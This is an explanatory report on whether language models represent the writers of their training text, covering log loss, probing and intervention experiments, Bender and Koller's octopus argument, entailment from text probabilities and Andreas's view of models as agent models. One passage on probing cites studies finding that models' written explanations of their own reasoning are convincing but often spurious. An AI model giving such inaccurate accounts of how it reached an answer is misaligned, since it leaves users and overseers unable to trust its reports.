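# How Far Language Models Model the Writer: From Author Metadata to Emulating Reasoning

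## What a text predictor is trained to do, and three grades of modeling the writer

A language model is a computer program that computes how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude compose their answers by picking words from those probabilities one after another. Developers train such a model by having it predict the next piece of an enormous number of existing texts, such as encyclopedia articles, forum arguments, novels and homework, almost all of them written by people. What a person writes next depends on who they are, what they believe and want, and sometimes a calculation they have just done in their head, so information about any of these could improve the model's predictions. How much of this information a trained model picks up is disputed.

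The dispute is partly about what "it models the writer" means. The phrase can mean that the model detects that a child is writing, that it represents what the child is trying to do, or that it works out the child's sum itself. Someone can consistently accept the first claim and deny the last, and an experiment that establishes the first does not settle the last.

### Next-token prediction and log loss

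Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A large model's vocabulary usually contains between 30,000 and 100,000 tokens, according to *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026). To predict one token, the network makes one forward pass. It converts the text so far into numbers, transforms them in a fixed number of successive layers, and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The numbers inside the layers are the network's internal activity, which researchers can record and alter.

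During training, the program then looks up the token that did come next and computes a penalty, the log loss:

loss = −log₂ p(the token that came next)

If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1, the loss is zero. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 2 bits for a quarter, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 15.6 bits on every token. The program then adjusts the network's weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats the process. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) gives the amount of training text as hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens.

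The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities are accurate. Before the toss of a fair coin, a model that outputs 0.5 for heads gets a penalty of 1 bit whichever side lands up. A model that outputs 0.9 gets 0.15 bits for heads and 3.32 bits for tails, an average of 1.74. The accurate model's 1 bit is the coin's entropy, the uncertainty that no amount of skill can remove. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2024) explains that −log₂ p is the number of bits an optimal code needs to store an event of probability p, so a model with a lower loss could compress the same text into a smaller file.

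This formula has no term for a writer, truth or reasoning, but it does not follow that a model trained on it can only be a table of word statistics. The training target is different from the machinery that training produces. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a comparison with evolution, which shaped human beings for survival and reproduction, yet a person solving a maths problem is thinking about maths. The essay also suggests that a child learns to add partly because only addition predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". A network trained to predict text might learn to calculate in the same way.

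The argument is sound, but it doesn't show how closely the network's calculation resembles the writer's. The essay's own example suggests that the resemblance isn't close. Anthropic researchers studied how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, and found that the network tracks its position in the line along a helix in a six-dimensional space, which is not how a typist counts characters.

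### Base models and post-training

A network with only this training is a base model, and it continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions, as on an exam paper. This is because base models are not trained to take turns or follow instructions (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026).

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by post-training. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, they continue the next-token training on a smaller collection of curated dialogues in which a user asks something and an assistant answers well. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, train the model toward answers that people, or other models used in their place, rate highly.

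After post-training, the model's probabilities are no longer just an estimate of what some writer would put next, because the assistant's preferences also affect them. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) describes a case in which a user is about to report the result of a coin flip that decides whether a harmless or a harmful task follows. The base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives the two results equal probability, while the post-trained model gives substantially more to the result that leads to the harmless task.

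A second comparison is closer to the subject because it tests how well models write as a member of a group would. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested three base models and their post-trained versions on 59 economic opinion questions from a Pew Research Center survey. In one condition, each model produced interview answers as an individual respondent, such as a Protestant or a very conservative person, and the researchers compared the spread of answers with the human survey. The base models came closer than their post-trained versions in every setting. They shrank the differences between groups to about 70 per cent of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. In the other condition, the models stated the percentages directly, and the post-trained versions generally did better. Post-training can therefore make a model worse at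 writing like a group but better at describing one. Because a result on a chatbot shows little about what prediction alone produces, results on chatbots and base models need separate treatment.

### How the writer enters the prediction

The writer is a hidden variable, something that shapes the text without being stated in it. Suppose that writers fall into types, and let w stand for the type. Probability theory then gives the next-token probability as a sum over types:

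p(next | context) = Σ_w p(w | context) × p(next | w, context)

The vertical bar means "given". The first factor is the probability, given the text so far, that the writer is of type w. The second is the probability that a writer of that type would continue with this token. Elmoznino and colleagues write the same equation with a general hidden variable, which can be anything from a style to the parameters of a task, and they describe the two factors as inferring the hidden variable and conditioning on it. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) had earlier treated a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input as inference of a hidden concept. It shows that this ability arises when the training text is a mixture of many simple random processes.

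Two equally common types of writer illustrate the formula. When choosing between "whilst" and "while", type A picks "whilst" with probability 0.9 and type B with probability 0.1. A model with no information about the writer's type can only average the two, giving "whilst" a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so its loss is 1 bit whichever word appears.

Suppose the earlier text favours type A by 4 to 1. The model then gives "whilst" a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The loss is 0.43 bits if "whilst" follows and 1.94 bits if "while" follows, for an expected loss of about 0.83 bits. If the type were certain, the model would give the writer's usual word a probability of 0.9, and the expected loss would be about 0.47 bits. Some loss remains even then because the writer is inconsistent.

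A model that jumps to a conclusion about the writer loses nearly all the benefit of the evidence. If it settled on type A because the odds were 4 to 1 and predicted 0.9, its average loss would be about 0.98 bits, hardly better than total ignorance. Log loss is therefore lower for a model that considers several possible writers and weights them by the evidence.

A model can infer the odds from the writer's earlier choices. If the odds start even and each choice depends only on the type, the loss on the first choice is 1 bit. After seeing that choice, a model that updates correctly has odds of 9 to 1 for one type, and its average loss on the second choice is 0.68 bits. The average loss is 0.59 bits on the third choice and keeps falling toward 0.47 as the type becomes clear. Elmoznino and colleagues show that the sum of such losses over a sequence equals the length of a known kind of compressed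 code, in which a model encodes each item after learning from all the items before it. Training on next-token loss therefore rewards a network for learning quickly from the text in front of it, including learning the writer's habits.

The formula is an identity, so it holds for the ideal probabilities however they are produced. A network can output 0.74 in the right places without any separable part that represents the type of writer. In the example, the correct update needs only a running count of "whilst" against "while". Much of the disagreement on this question is about whether such a count should be called a "representation of the writer" or just a pattern in the text.

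There is some evidence that trained models represent such quantities. *Deep de Finetti* (2023) starts from the mathematical result that, for sequences whose order does not matter, learning to predict the next item is implicitly equivalent to inferring the hidden distribution behind the items. The mix of topics in a document depends little on word order, so it is a convenient test. A simple classifier could recover the topic mix from the internal activity of GPT-2, Llama 2 and BERT, in a form close to what a standard statistical topic model extracts. But topic is about the easiest hidden variable to infer, since word counts nearly determine it.

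### Three grades of modeling the writer

This report uses three grades to separate the different claims and sort the arguments and experiments that follow. The grades are a working division and do not come from the literature.

Grade 1 is author metadata. The model tracks facts about the writer and the setting, such as genre, age, region, skill or identity. Grade 2 is beliefs and goals. The model represents what the writer believes and is trying to do, and predicts from that. Grade 3 is the writer's reasoning. In the weak form, the model reaches the same answer as the writer, and in the strong form it does so by the same steps.

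Someone has typed up a page from a pupil's exercise book. It has the date, a spelling mistake, and then the problem 19 × 23. The pupil's answer comes next.

A grade 1 model predicts a pupil's style: short lines, few words, and a number after the equals sign. A grade 2 model also represents that the pupil wants the product of the two numbers, so it assigns low probability to 42, their sum. If the pupil has written a false intermediate result, the model predicts that the next line will build on it. Jacob Andreas's description of the writer as an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions belongs at this grade.

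At grade 3, the predictor has to work through the multiplication. To find 19 × 23 by the method taught in school, a pupil multiplies 9 × 3 to get 27, writes 7 and carries 2. Then 1 × 3 is 3, and adding the carried 2 makes 5, which gives 57. Next, 19 × 20 is 380, so the total is 437. A pupil who forgets the carried 2 gets 37 instead of 57 and ends with 417.

The grades differ in what they save. Suppose that one pupil in five at this level drops the carry, and treat the whole answer as a single token. Four imaginary predictors then pay the following on average:

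| Predictor | Where it puts its probability | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expects some three-digit number | Evenly over all 900 | 9.8 bits |
| Uses rough size and last digit | Evenly over the ten numbers from 400 to 499 that end in 7 | 3.3 bits |
| Multiplies correctly and ignores the pupil | 0.99 on 437, the rest spread evenly over the other three-digit numbers | 3.3 bits |
| Allows for the pupil's slip | 0.8 on 437, 0.2 on 417 | 0.7 bits |

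In the two middle rows, a model that does the arithmetic perfectly but makes no allowance for the pupil does no better than one that uses two crude clues that don't require the full multiplication. Log loss penalizes a model for failing to predict what the writer wrote, so knowing the correct value of 19 × 23 helps only to the extent that the writer arrives at it.

The table also shows that the grades do not form a simple progression. A pocket calculator gets 437 without modeling the pupil. A predictor that reaches the right answer is modeling this writer's reasoning only to the extent that its answer would change with the writer, to 417 for a pupil who drops carries. Choosing between 437 and 417 requires knowing how careful the pupil is, which is grade 1 information. An argument that needs grade 3 may therefore also need grade 1, but not the reverse.

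### The same answer and the same steps

A network can get 437 without following the pupil's steps. It might compute 20 × 23 = 460 and subtract 23, or it might have memorized the product from training. Neither route produces the pupil's intermediate results, 57 and 380. Matching only the pupil's answer is the weak form of grade 3. For pure prediction it is as good as the strong form, because the loss depends only on the probabilities the network outputs, not on how it computes them.

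A mistake like 417 seems to be better evidence that the network follows the same steps as the pupil, because the school method easily produces 417 and few other methods do. But a network could also learn that careless pupils tend to get an answer 20 below the right one on this sort of problem, and subtract 20 without following the pupil's steps. Distinguishing this shortcut from the pupil's steps requires either testing many different problems, on which the shortcut will eventually fail, or examining the inside of the network.

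Where the reasoning happens also matters. If the pupil writes out the lines 19 × 3 = 57 and 19 × 20 = 380, the model only has to read them and add. If the pupil writes only the final number, a model that predicts it at once must do the whole calculation in a single forward pass, and the fixed number of layers limits how much it can compute. A report that a model "follows the writer's reasoning" may refer to either case.

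### Writer and character

The writer is the person or process that produced the text. Texts also contain characters, and what is true of a character may not be true of the writer. Suppose a teacher prepares a worksheet with the line "Tom writes 19 × 23 = 417. Find his mistake." Tom believes that the product is 417. The teacher believes that it is 437 and chose 417 because it results from dropping a carry. The careless pupil's page has the same digits, but the pupil moves on to the next problem, while the teacher leaves a blank for the explanation. A model that tracked only the belief stated in the text would predict the wrong continuation for one of the two pages.

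Experiments have the same problem. If a signal inside a model rises when a text expresses anger, the signal may track an angry writer, an angry character in a calm writer's novel, or angry vocabulary. Researchers can distinguish these only by using texts that vary them separately.

Two parties write a chat transcript, but post-training computes its loss only on the assistant's part, as *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* notes, so the user's words serve only as context. When a chatbot is told to answer as a conservative voter, the assistant is arguably the writer and the voter a character it plays. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that post-trained models may have given such similar interview answers because a single assistant character was playing every respondent. They acknowledge that post-training may instead narrow the range of outputs without any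 such character, and their data do not distinguish between the two explanations. In either case, a chatbot's impression of a voter is poor evidence of how a base model represents the voters who wrote parts of its training text.

### Four tests for the evidence

Four questions catch most of the ways a claim about what a network represents can fail. Can an observer read the property off the network? Does the network use the property? Does the finding hold when the topic changes? And, for the strong form of grade 3 only, do the network's steps match the writer's?

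Researchers usually look for a property of the writer in a network's internal activity by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on that activity. To test for the writer's age, they would run pages by children and adults through the model, record the activity at the last token of each page, train the probe to tell the two groups apart, and check it on pages it was not trained on.

A probe's high score means little without a baseline. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, reports that probes extract significant information even from networks with random weights. It also describes a control devised by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, which assigns the labels at random, so that a probe can succeed only by memorizing them, and subtracts the score on these labels from the score on the real ones. The difference can be small, as in a case from Elena Voita and Ivan Titov,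 cited in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), where accuracy was 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control. Voita and Titov separated the two far better by measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels with the probe's help, which was 85 thousand for the real labels and 470 thousand for the random ones. A probe may also miss a property that the network holds, because the probe is too simple for the form the property takes there.

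Surface features of the text provide another baseline. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether models tell texts by people from texts by AI. He used six base models and their post-trained versions on three sets of German texts: chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. His measure, d′, is 0 when a score does not separate the two classes and negative when it ranks them the wrong way round. The probes separated the classes in every model, with a median d′ of 1.35 on the short chats and 3.70 on the textbook summaries. But on the chats, a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 1.73, and a probe on the input tokens, before any layer had processed them, reached 1.48. Most of the information about the writer was therefore available from surface features, so results like this support grade 1 at most.

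**Using it.** A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example. A network receives three numbers, i, j and k, and has three internal units. The first holds i + j, the second i + j + k, and the third k. The output copies the second unit and ignores the others. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first unit, yet overwriting that unit would not change the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that large networks can also carry unused quantities left over from earlier processing.

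To show that a network uses a property, researchers intervene on its internal activity and check whether the output changes as expected. They may push the activity along the direction a probe found (steering), delete the property, or paste in activity from a different run (patching). *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) bases its definition of when a network has a model of the world on this combination of probing and intervention.

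Earlier results are mixed on whether networks use the information that probes find. Belinkov describes work by Mario Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe for whether a verb should be singular or plural to adjust a language model's activity, which improved the model on sentences that test this. Yanai Elazar and colleagues deleted properties such as parts of speech and found that a property that a probe reads easily may matter little to the predictions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) explains how both can happen. It split the activity of a post-trained model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, into many separate features and found that a published probe for truthfulness had picked up some features that the model used and many that it did not need. The features that the probe weighted most overlapped by only about 12 per cent with those that the model relied on. Deleting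 features that both shared flipped up to 27 per cent of the model's outputs, compared with 6 per cent for the same number of features that only the probe used and 1 per cent for random ones.

The probe that reads a property of the writer most accurately may not be the best one for steering the model's behaviour. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies how the chat model LLaMa2Chat-13B represents its user, who writes half the conversation. One set of probes was trained on the model's activity at the end of an added sentence, "I think the [attribute] of this user is", and another on its activity at the end of the user's own last message. For gender, the first set read the user more accurately (0.94 against 0.91), but the second set was better for steering, shifting the answers as intended on 93 per cent of the questions,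 against 80 per cent for the first. GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat wrote the conversations, so the figures describe simulated users, and GPT-4 judged the shifts.

The gap also appears in the behaviour of the models Laubrock tested. When he asked them directly whether a person or an AI had written a text, many answers were near chance, and a considerable number ranked the texts backwards. This was also true of several base models, though post-training lowered d′ by a further 0.34 on average. Putting sixteen labelled examples in the prompt improved most of the models he tried, so part of the problem was which features of the text they took as signs of an AI. These results show that the models' answers did not reflect the information about authorship, but the models may still use it when they predict the next token, which is what a claim about modeling the writer concerns.

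A probe trained to detect children's writing may instead learn the topics children write about, such as football. Laubrock partly guarded against this by keeping all texts derived from the same human original together, so that no probe was tested on a variant of a text it was trained on. The finding still broke down across kinds of text. A probe trained on the newspaper segments ranked the chat messages in the wrong order in Gemma 3 and Qwen3, with a median d′ between −0.46 and −0.60. Probes trained on the chats transferred to the newspapers in the right direction, but weakly.

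Models' answers showed the same problem. Laubrock fine-tuned one base model with about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts mixed into its data. Its answers improved on newspapers and textbooks but reversed on the chats. The network had a set of cues that happened to go with AI authorship in the news, not a general representation of "an AI wrote this". Claims that a model represents a writer's skill or honesty need to be tested on other collections of texts too, because high accuracy within one collection is not enough.

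**Matching the steps.** For 19 × 23, the strong form of grade 3 predicts that the network represents both 57 and 380 internally and adds them. A probe could look for both numbers. The decisive test is to replace the 57 with 37 inside the network and see whether the answer drops to 417. If the network had instead computed 20 × 23 − 23, there would be no 57 to replace, and overwriting the place where a probe seemed to find one should not lower the answer by 20.

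When the steps are written out, an experimenter can run an easier version of this test by changing the written 57 to 37 and checking whether the next line follows the edit. If it does, the model is using the written steps. This does not show that the steps a model writes out itself are how it reached its answer. Chen and colleagues, citing earlier studies, describe language models as highly unreliable on this point, with explanations that are convincing but often spurious.

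## The view that patterns in text are enough

The simplest account of a language model is that it learns regularities in text and uses them to predict what comes next, and that the writer's thoughts play no part in the calculation. Several of the best-known criticisms of language models rest on some version of this account.

### Word counts

In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a way to generate an imitation of English. You open a book at random and write down a word, then open it somewhere else, read until that word appears, and write down the word that follows it. Repeating this with each new word gives a string in which most neighbouring pairs of words are plausible but the whole means nothing. The method amounts to drawing from a table of which words follow which, with no information about who wrote them.

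Tables that cover more of the preceding words give better English, but there is soon too little text to count, because most longer sentences are new. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, estimated how much text it would take to compare the probabilities of short sentences by counting. Four-word sentences would need about 10 billion sentences of text, roughly the size of the training set of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. Ten-word sentences would need ten million times as much. A neural network avoids this problem by treating similar contexts alike, so it can assign a sensible probability to a sentence that nobody has written before. On the view that patterns in text are enough, this similarity is still only a matter of which words occur together.

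In 1951, Shannon estimated how predictable English is by having people guess a text letter by letter, and arrived at a lower bound of about 0.6 bits per letter. Their guesses drew on whatever they knew about people who write, so the experiment doesn't show how close a predictor could get to that bound using only patterns in text.

### Bender and Koller's octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) base an argument about what a language model can learn on the fact that it sees only text. They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, its form. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and the communicative intent that a speaker uses it to convey, and that intent concerns something outside language. For example, the intent behind "Open the window!" concerns an actual window.

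Conventional meaning lies between the expression and the speaker's intent, and it stays constant wherever the expression occurs. A listener gets the conventional meaning from the words, then infers the intent from the situation and a guess at the speaker's state of mind. Someone who hears that a photographer asked a man to "do a Napoleon" has to work out that the photographer wanted him to put a hand inside his coat flap. Bender and Koller define understanding as recovering the intent from the expression.

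The argument is that training text contains expressions but not the intents behind them or the things they are about. A learner that never sees expressions together with those intents or things has too little information to learn how they are related. More text doesn't help, because it adds only more expressions.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and in time it predicts B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

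The octopus handles small talk well, because people exchange such messages mostly for company. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks what B thinks, the octopus notices that "coconut" appears where "mango" used to and replies with one of B's phrases, "Cool idea, great job!" A accepts the reply because she supplies its meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no useful reply, because it has never connected the word "stick" with an actual stick.

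Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot would do far better, but that is weak evidence against their argument, because post-training adds human judgments to the text and people have written a great deal online about bears. The octopus in their thought experiment had only two people's messages to learn from.

In a second example, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but with none of the programs' inputs or outputs. They expect it to fail if asked to run a program. They concede that the code includes unit tests, which state what a function should return for a given input, and that a learner equipped to recognize these could conceivably learn what Java means. But ordinary English also contains something like unit tests. People write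 down a request and then what the other person did, or a recipe and then a complaint that the cake collapsed. Whether a network can use such passages without help from its developer is an empirical question that the octopus thought experiment can't settle.

### Parrots and prices

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) applied the argument to text that models generate. It argued that readers interpret any text by forming a partial picture of the person behind it, and do so from habit even when there is none. Readers therefore supply the coherence they see in machine text. The paper called a language model a stochastic parrot because, in its view, the model strings together forms from its training data according to how they tend to combine, with no reference to meaning.

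This view had some experimental support. Bender and Koller describe two studies of BERT, a Google network that learns by filling in missing words. BERT had done surprisingly well on a test of argument comprehension, but its score fell to chance when Niven and Kao added negated versions of the questions, so that telltale words no longer pointed to the right answer. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another largely by how many words they share. On questions they designed so that this shortcut gives the wrong answer, BERT scored well below chance. In both studies, however, researchers had trained BERT further on examples of the task, so the shortcuts may come more from flaws in those examples than from learning to predict text.

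*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans, *Science*, 2025) gives the people who wrote the training text a larger role. It groups large models with writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies as ways for people to use what others know. A market price summarizes the knowledge of many buyers and sellers, none of whom needs to understand the whole market. A language model similarly summarizes its training text, losing some detail, as a compressed photograph does. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is indirectly using what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

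On this view, the writers matter collectively, and the model needs no representation of any one of them. But the comparison with prices fails here because a price is the same for everyone who reads it, while a language model's output changes with the context. A nurse's cover letter should draw on different earlier writers from a welder's, so some process has to select the relevant ones. The sum over writer types in the formula for next-token prediction describes that selection.

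Farrell and Shalizi (2026) add in *AI as Social Technology* that seeing large models as self-motivated agents in the making is a category error. They may well be right, but something without motives can still represent people who have them, as a novel does.

### Marks without the trait

The best argument for leaving the writer out is that a model can learn about the writer's type only from the text. This is why a running count of "whilst" against "while" was enough to give the right odds. The same could hold for many marks of British writing at once, such as "whilst", "colour" and dates with the day first. A network might learn that each of these makes "lorry" more likely than "truck" without having anything inside it that represents being British.

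If 50 such marks each bear on 200 later word choices, though, a network that links each mark directly to each choice needs up to 10,000 associations. A network that first combines the marks into a single quantity, and then predicts from that, needs about 250. In the second network, a mark can also influence the prediction of a word that never appeared alongside it in training. Limited capacity and a steady supply of new texts both favour the second design, but they don't guarantee it.

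A defender of patterns can reply that this middle quantity is only a bundle of marks that tend to occur together. That reply can be tested on a new kind of text, where the same marks may not occur together. Laubrock's probes for AI authorship had apparently found such a bundle, since they ranked chat messages backwards after training on newspaper articles. A quantity that kept tracking British writers through chats, recipes and legal letters, with different marks in each, would more plausibly represent the trait.

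### Which grades the argument denies

None of this is strong evidence against grade 1, the tracking of facts about the writer, and the critics themselves rely on something close to it. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argues in part that models absorb the outlook of the people who write most online. GPT-2's developers collected its training text from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 per cent were aged 18 to 29. The paper also reports that McGuffie and Newhouse got GPT-3 to write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist. A model whose output changes with the kind of person supposed to be writing behaves as grade 1 describes, whatever happens inside it. Experiments on author identification measure the extent of this tracking.

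Bender and Koller deny that a system trained only on text can learn communicative intent. An intent is a goal, so their denial covers grade 2, the writer's beliefs and goals. But they expect the octopus to fail because people keep forming new intents, so it would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of message and reply. If so, a predictor with access to intents would predict better. The octopus example therefore supports the claim that patterns are all a text-trained system can get, but not the claim that patterns are enough for the best possible prediction.

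The more often intent makes a difference, the more training rewards a grasp of it. Suppose one message in a thousand is like the bear message, and knowing what A wants would save 20 bits in predicting the reply. The average saving is then 0.02 bits per message, which is small compared with what grammar and topic save but still useful in a very large corpus.

The argument also covers grade 3, the writer's reasoning, at least when the reasoning is about the world. Working out what B would say about the catapult requires knowing what rope does. The argument is much less convincing for the pupil's 19 × 23, because the rules that connect digits to one another are visible on the page. An octopus that had read enough worked sums might learn to multiply without finding out what numbers are used to count.

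Bender and Koller's discussion of machine translation shows that they are making a claim about meaning, not forecasting what text predictors will be able to do. Some systems learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, with no matched pairs. Bender and Koller write that if these systems ever equalled those trained on matched pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but their argument would instead imply that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

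### The training task and the mechanism

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, uses his comparison with evolution to object to the word "just" in "just a next-token predictor", since the phrase describes only the training task. He adds that prediction shapes people too. According to predictive coding, an influential theory in neuroscience, the brain organizes itself by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting the errors, yet we don't conclude that a person reasoning about a tiger is only predicting sensations.

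This is a good reply to the image of the parrot, which describes a mechanism and which its authors defend mainly by pointing to the training data. It does not answer the octopus argument, because Bender and Koller allow the octopus any mechanism, however clever, and locate the problem in the input it gets through the cable. Predictive coding even supports them a little, because the brain gets sensory input from tigers, while a text predictor gets only what people have written about them. Alexander mentions the difference between tokens and sense data as an objection but leaves it for another time.

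### Entailment from text probabilities

A reply to Bender and Koller has to show that text carries information about meaning. Merrill and colleagues proved a result of this kind for entailment, in which one sentence must be true if another is. Their proof assumes that writers choose sentences in light of what they believe.

In the simplest version, writers pick at random among the sentences they believe, with stopping always an option. Suppose that a third of writers believe John has no cat, a third that he has one and a third that he has two, and that the only sentences available are "John has no cat", "John has a cat" and "John has two cats". A writer who has just written "John has two cats" must believe he has two, so the writer is equally likely to repeat the sentence, write "John has a cat" or stop. After "John has a cat", the odds are 3 to 2 that the writer believes in one cat, so a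 repetition has a probability of 0.43 and "John has two cats" only 0.13. In general, one sentence entails another exactly when the second is as likely to follow the first as a repetition of the first is, so someone who knew only the probabilities could work out which sentences entail which.

Real writers don't choose at random. In the fuller version they prefer sentences that tell the reader something new, weighed against the effort of writing them, and they never gain by stating what the reader already knows. Sentence x then entails sentence y exactly when

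p(x, then y) / p(x, then stop) = p(y, then y) / p(y, then stop)

If x entails y, writing y after x or writing y twice adds no information. Writers do either at a rate that depends only on the effort of writing y compared with stopping, so the probability of writing y divided by the probability of stopping is the same after x as after y. According to a later correction, testing for this equality can also give a false positive when x and y nearly contradict each other.

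Merrill and colleagues tried the formula on artificial text with three possible states of the world and seven utterances. They found entailment reflected in the probabilities of a trigram model, which predicts each item from the two before it. This counts against Bender and Koller's premise, because it shows traces of meaning in the form of the text. It is less damaging to the economical account, because a trigram model is the kind of table Shannon used. The model carried the information without representing a writer or a belief, and the experimenters supplied the equation that extracted it.

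They doubted that the test would work on neural networks trained on ordinary text, partly because people rarely write the same sentence twice, so its probability is poorly estimated. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, using base models such as GPT-2, OPT and Llama and some post-trained ones. On four general collections of sentence pairs, the probabilities separated entailed pairs from the rest well above chance but far from perfectly, and models that were better at predicting text generally did this better.

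But in these collections, entailed pairs got the higher score, not the lower one the theory predicts, because a sentence was more likely to come next if the text before it entailed it. Sentences that depended on "and" or "or" did match the prediction, and those about numbers mostly did too.

The assumption that writers avoid redundancy is probably at fault. The researchers searched books, news, reviews and encyclopedia articles for sentences that followed logically from the five before them, and found between 0.24 per cent (Wikipedia) and 1.88 per cent (a news collection). Writers who never repeated themselves would produce fewer than about one in 20,000. Of the sentences found, 44 per cent were repetitions and 36 per cent were summaries or conclusions, such as a restaurant reviewer's statement of being "fairly disappointed" in the oysters after listing what was wrong with them. The reversal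 remained when the researchers allowed for writers who repeat themselves in case the reader missed something. Allowing for explanations, which make a conclusion easier to take in, might remove it, but the researchers call this account preliminary and add that errors in the models' probabilities could also be responsible.

Even so, it is hard to maintain after this that text holds no trace of meaning, or that models trained on it pick none up. But the meaning they pick up falls short of a writer's intent. An octopus could learn that having two coconuts implies having one and still not recognize a coconut. Entailment is also the same for every writer, so a model could track it perfectly without representing anything about what a particular writer believes. Jacob Andreas has argued, from a toy data set, that a text-trained network can recover those beliefs as well.

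## The view that prediction infers the writer's beliefs and goals

Documents on the web often contradict one another, but most are fairly consistent internally. One author may write that a vaccine is safe and another that it isn't, and each usually keeps to that position throughout. A predictor that infers an author's beliefs from the first paragraph can therefore narrow down what the author will claim in the rest of the page. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, uses this consistency to answer the argument that text alone cannot teach a system anything about communicative intent.

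### Two claims

Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, makes two claims. The first (C1) is that a model predicting the next word sometimes infers approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who produced the text, and of other agents mentioned in it. The second (C2) is that these representations then cause the model's predictions, so they relate to the generated text as a person's state of mind relates to what the person says. A probe can support C1, but supporting C2 requires an intervention that changes the representations and tests whether the predictions change as expected.

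C1 covers both writers and characters, so evidence about a character would be enough to support it without showing anything about the writer. Andreas also hedges C1 heavily. He doesn't claim that models are human-like in general, and he compares the beliefs and goals he means to those of a robot's planning or navigation software.

Andreas's opening examples show both success and failure. In one, Pat, a physicist, watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber, and the model writes that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When the prompt describes Pat as new to the demonstration, the model writes that Pat expects the ball to land first and that this is incorrect. In another example, the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, yet she always made it for them. No author with coherent beliefs would write that, and Andreas thinks such failures account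 for much of the poor text models produce. All these samples come from text-davinci-002, a post-trained version of GPT-3, so they illustrate his idea but are weak evidence about what models learn from prediction alone.

### From beliefs to text

Andreas describes the writer using the belief-desire-intention model, citing a 1987 book by the philosopher Michael Bratman. In this model, an agent has beliefs B about the state of the world and desires D, which rank possible future states. The agent uses these to form an intention I about what to do. A communicative intention is a plan to convey something to other people so that they will act in a way that serves the agent's desires. The agent carries out this plan by producing an utterance U.

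A body of text then arises in three steps. A writer with some beliefs and desires comes from the population, with probability p(B, D). The writer forms an intention, with probability p(I | B, D), and puts it into words, with probability p(U | I). Training text contains only the words, so the probability of a given piece of text is a sum over all the beliefs, desires and intentions that could have led to it:

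p(U) = Σ p(B, D) × p(I | B, D) × p(U | I)

Andreas describes a language model as a smoothed version of this distribution. The equation has the same form as the earlier sum over types of writer, except that a type is now a combination of beliefs, desires and an intention.

The distinction between beliefs and goals matters because the same belief can lead to different texts. Suppose a diner and a restaurant owner both think the oysters are bad. The diner wants to warn people and writes "avoid the oysters". The owner wants customers and writes "the best oysters in town". A diner who loved the oysters might write the same thing. The owner will probably give the opening hours next, while the happy diner may describe the wine. A predictor that tracks only the praise for the oysters can't distinguish these continuations.

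Andreas gives the example of a text that expresses a rare belief, beginning "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Few or no training documents will contain this opening, and a plausible continuation depends on what else someone with that belief would believe.

In this account, a person has beliefs before starting to write, whereas a model starts without a commitment to any particular set of beliefs, and each word it samples narrows down who the author could be. Andreas concludes that when the people who wrote the training text disagreed about a proposition, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to believe or disbelieve it, and that only the author the model is imitating in a given context has a belief.

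### The incoherent encyclopedia

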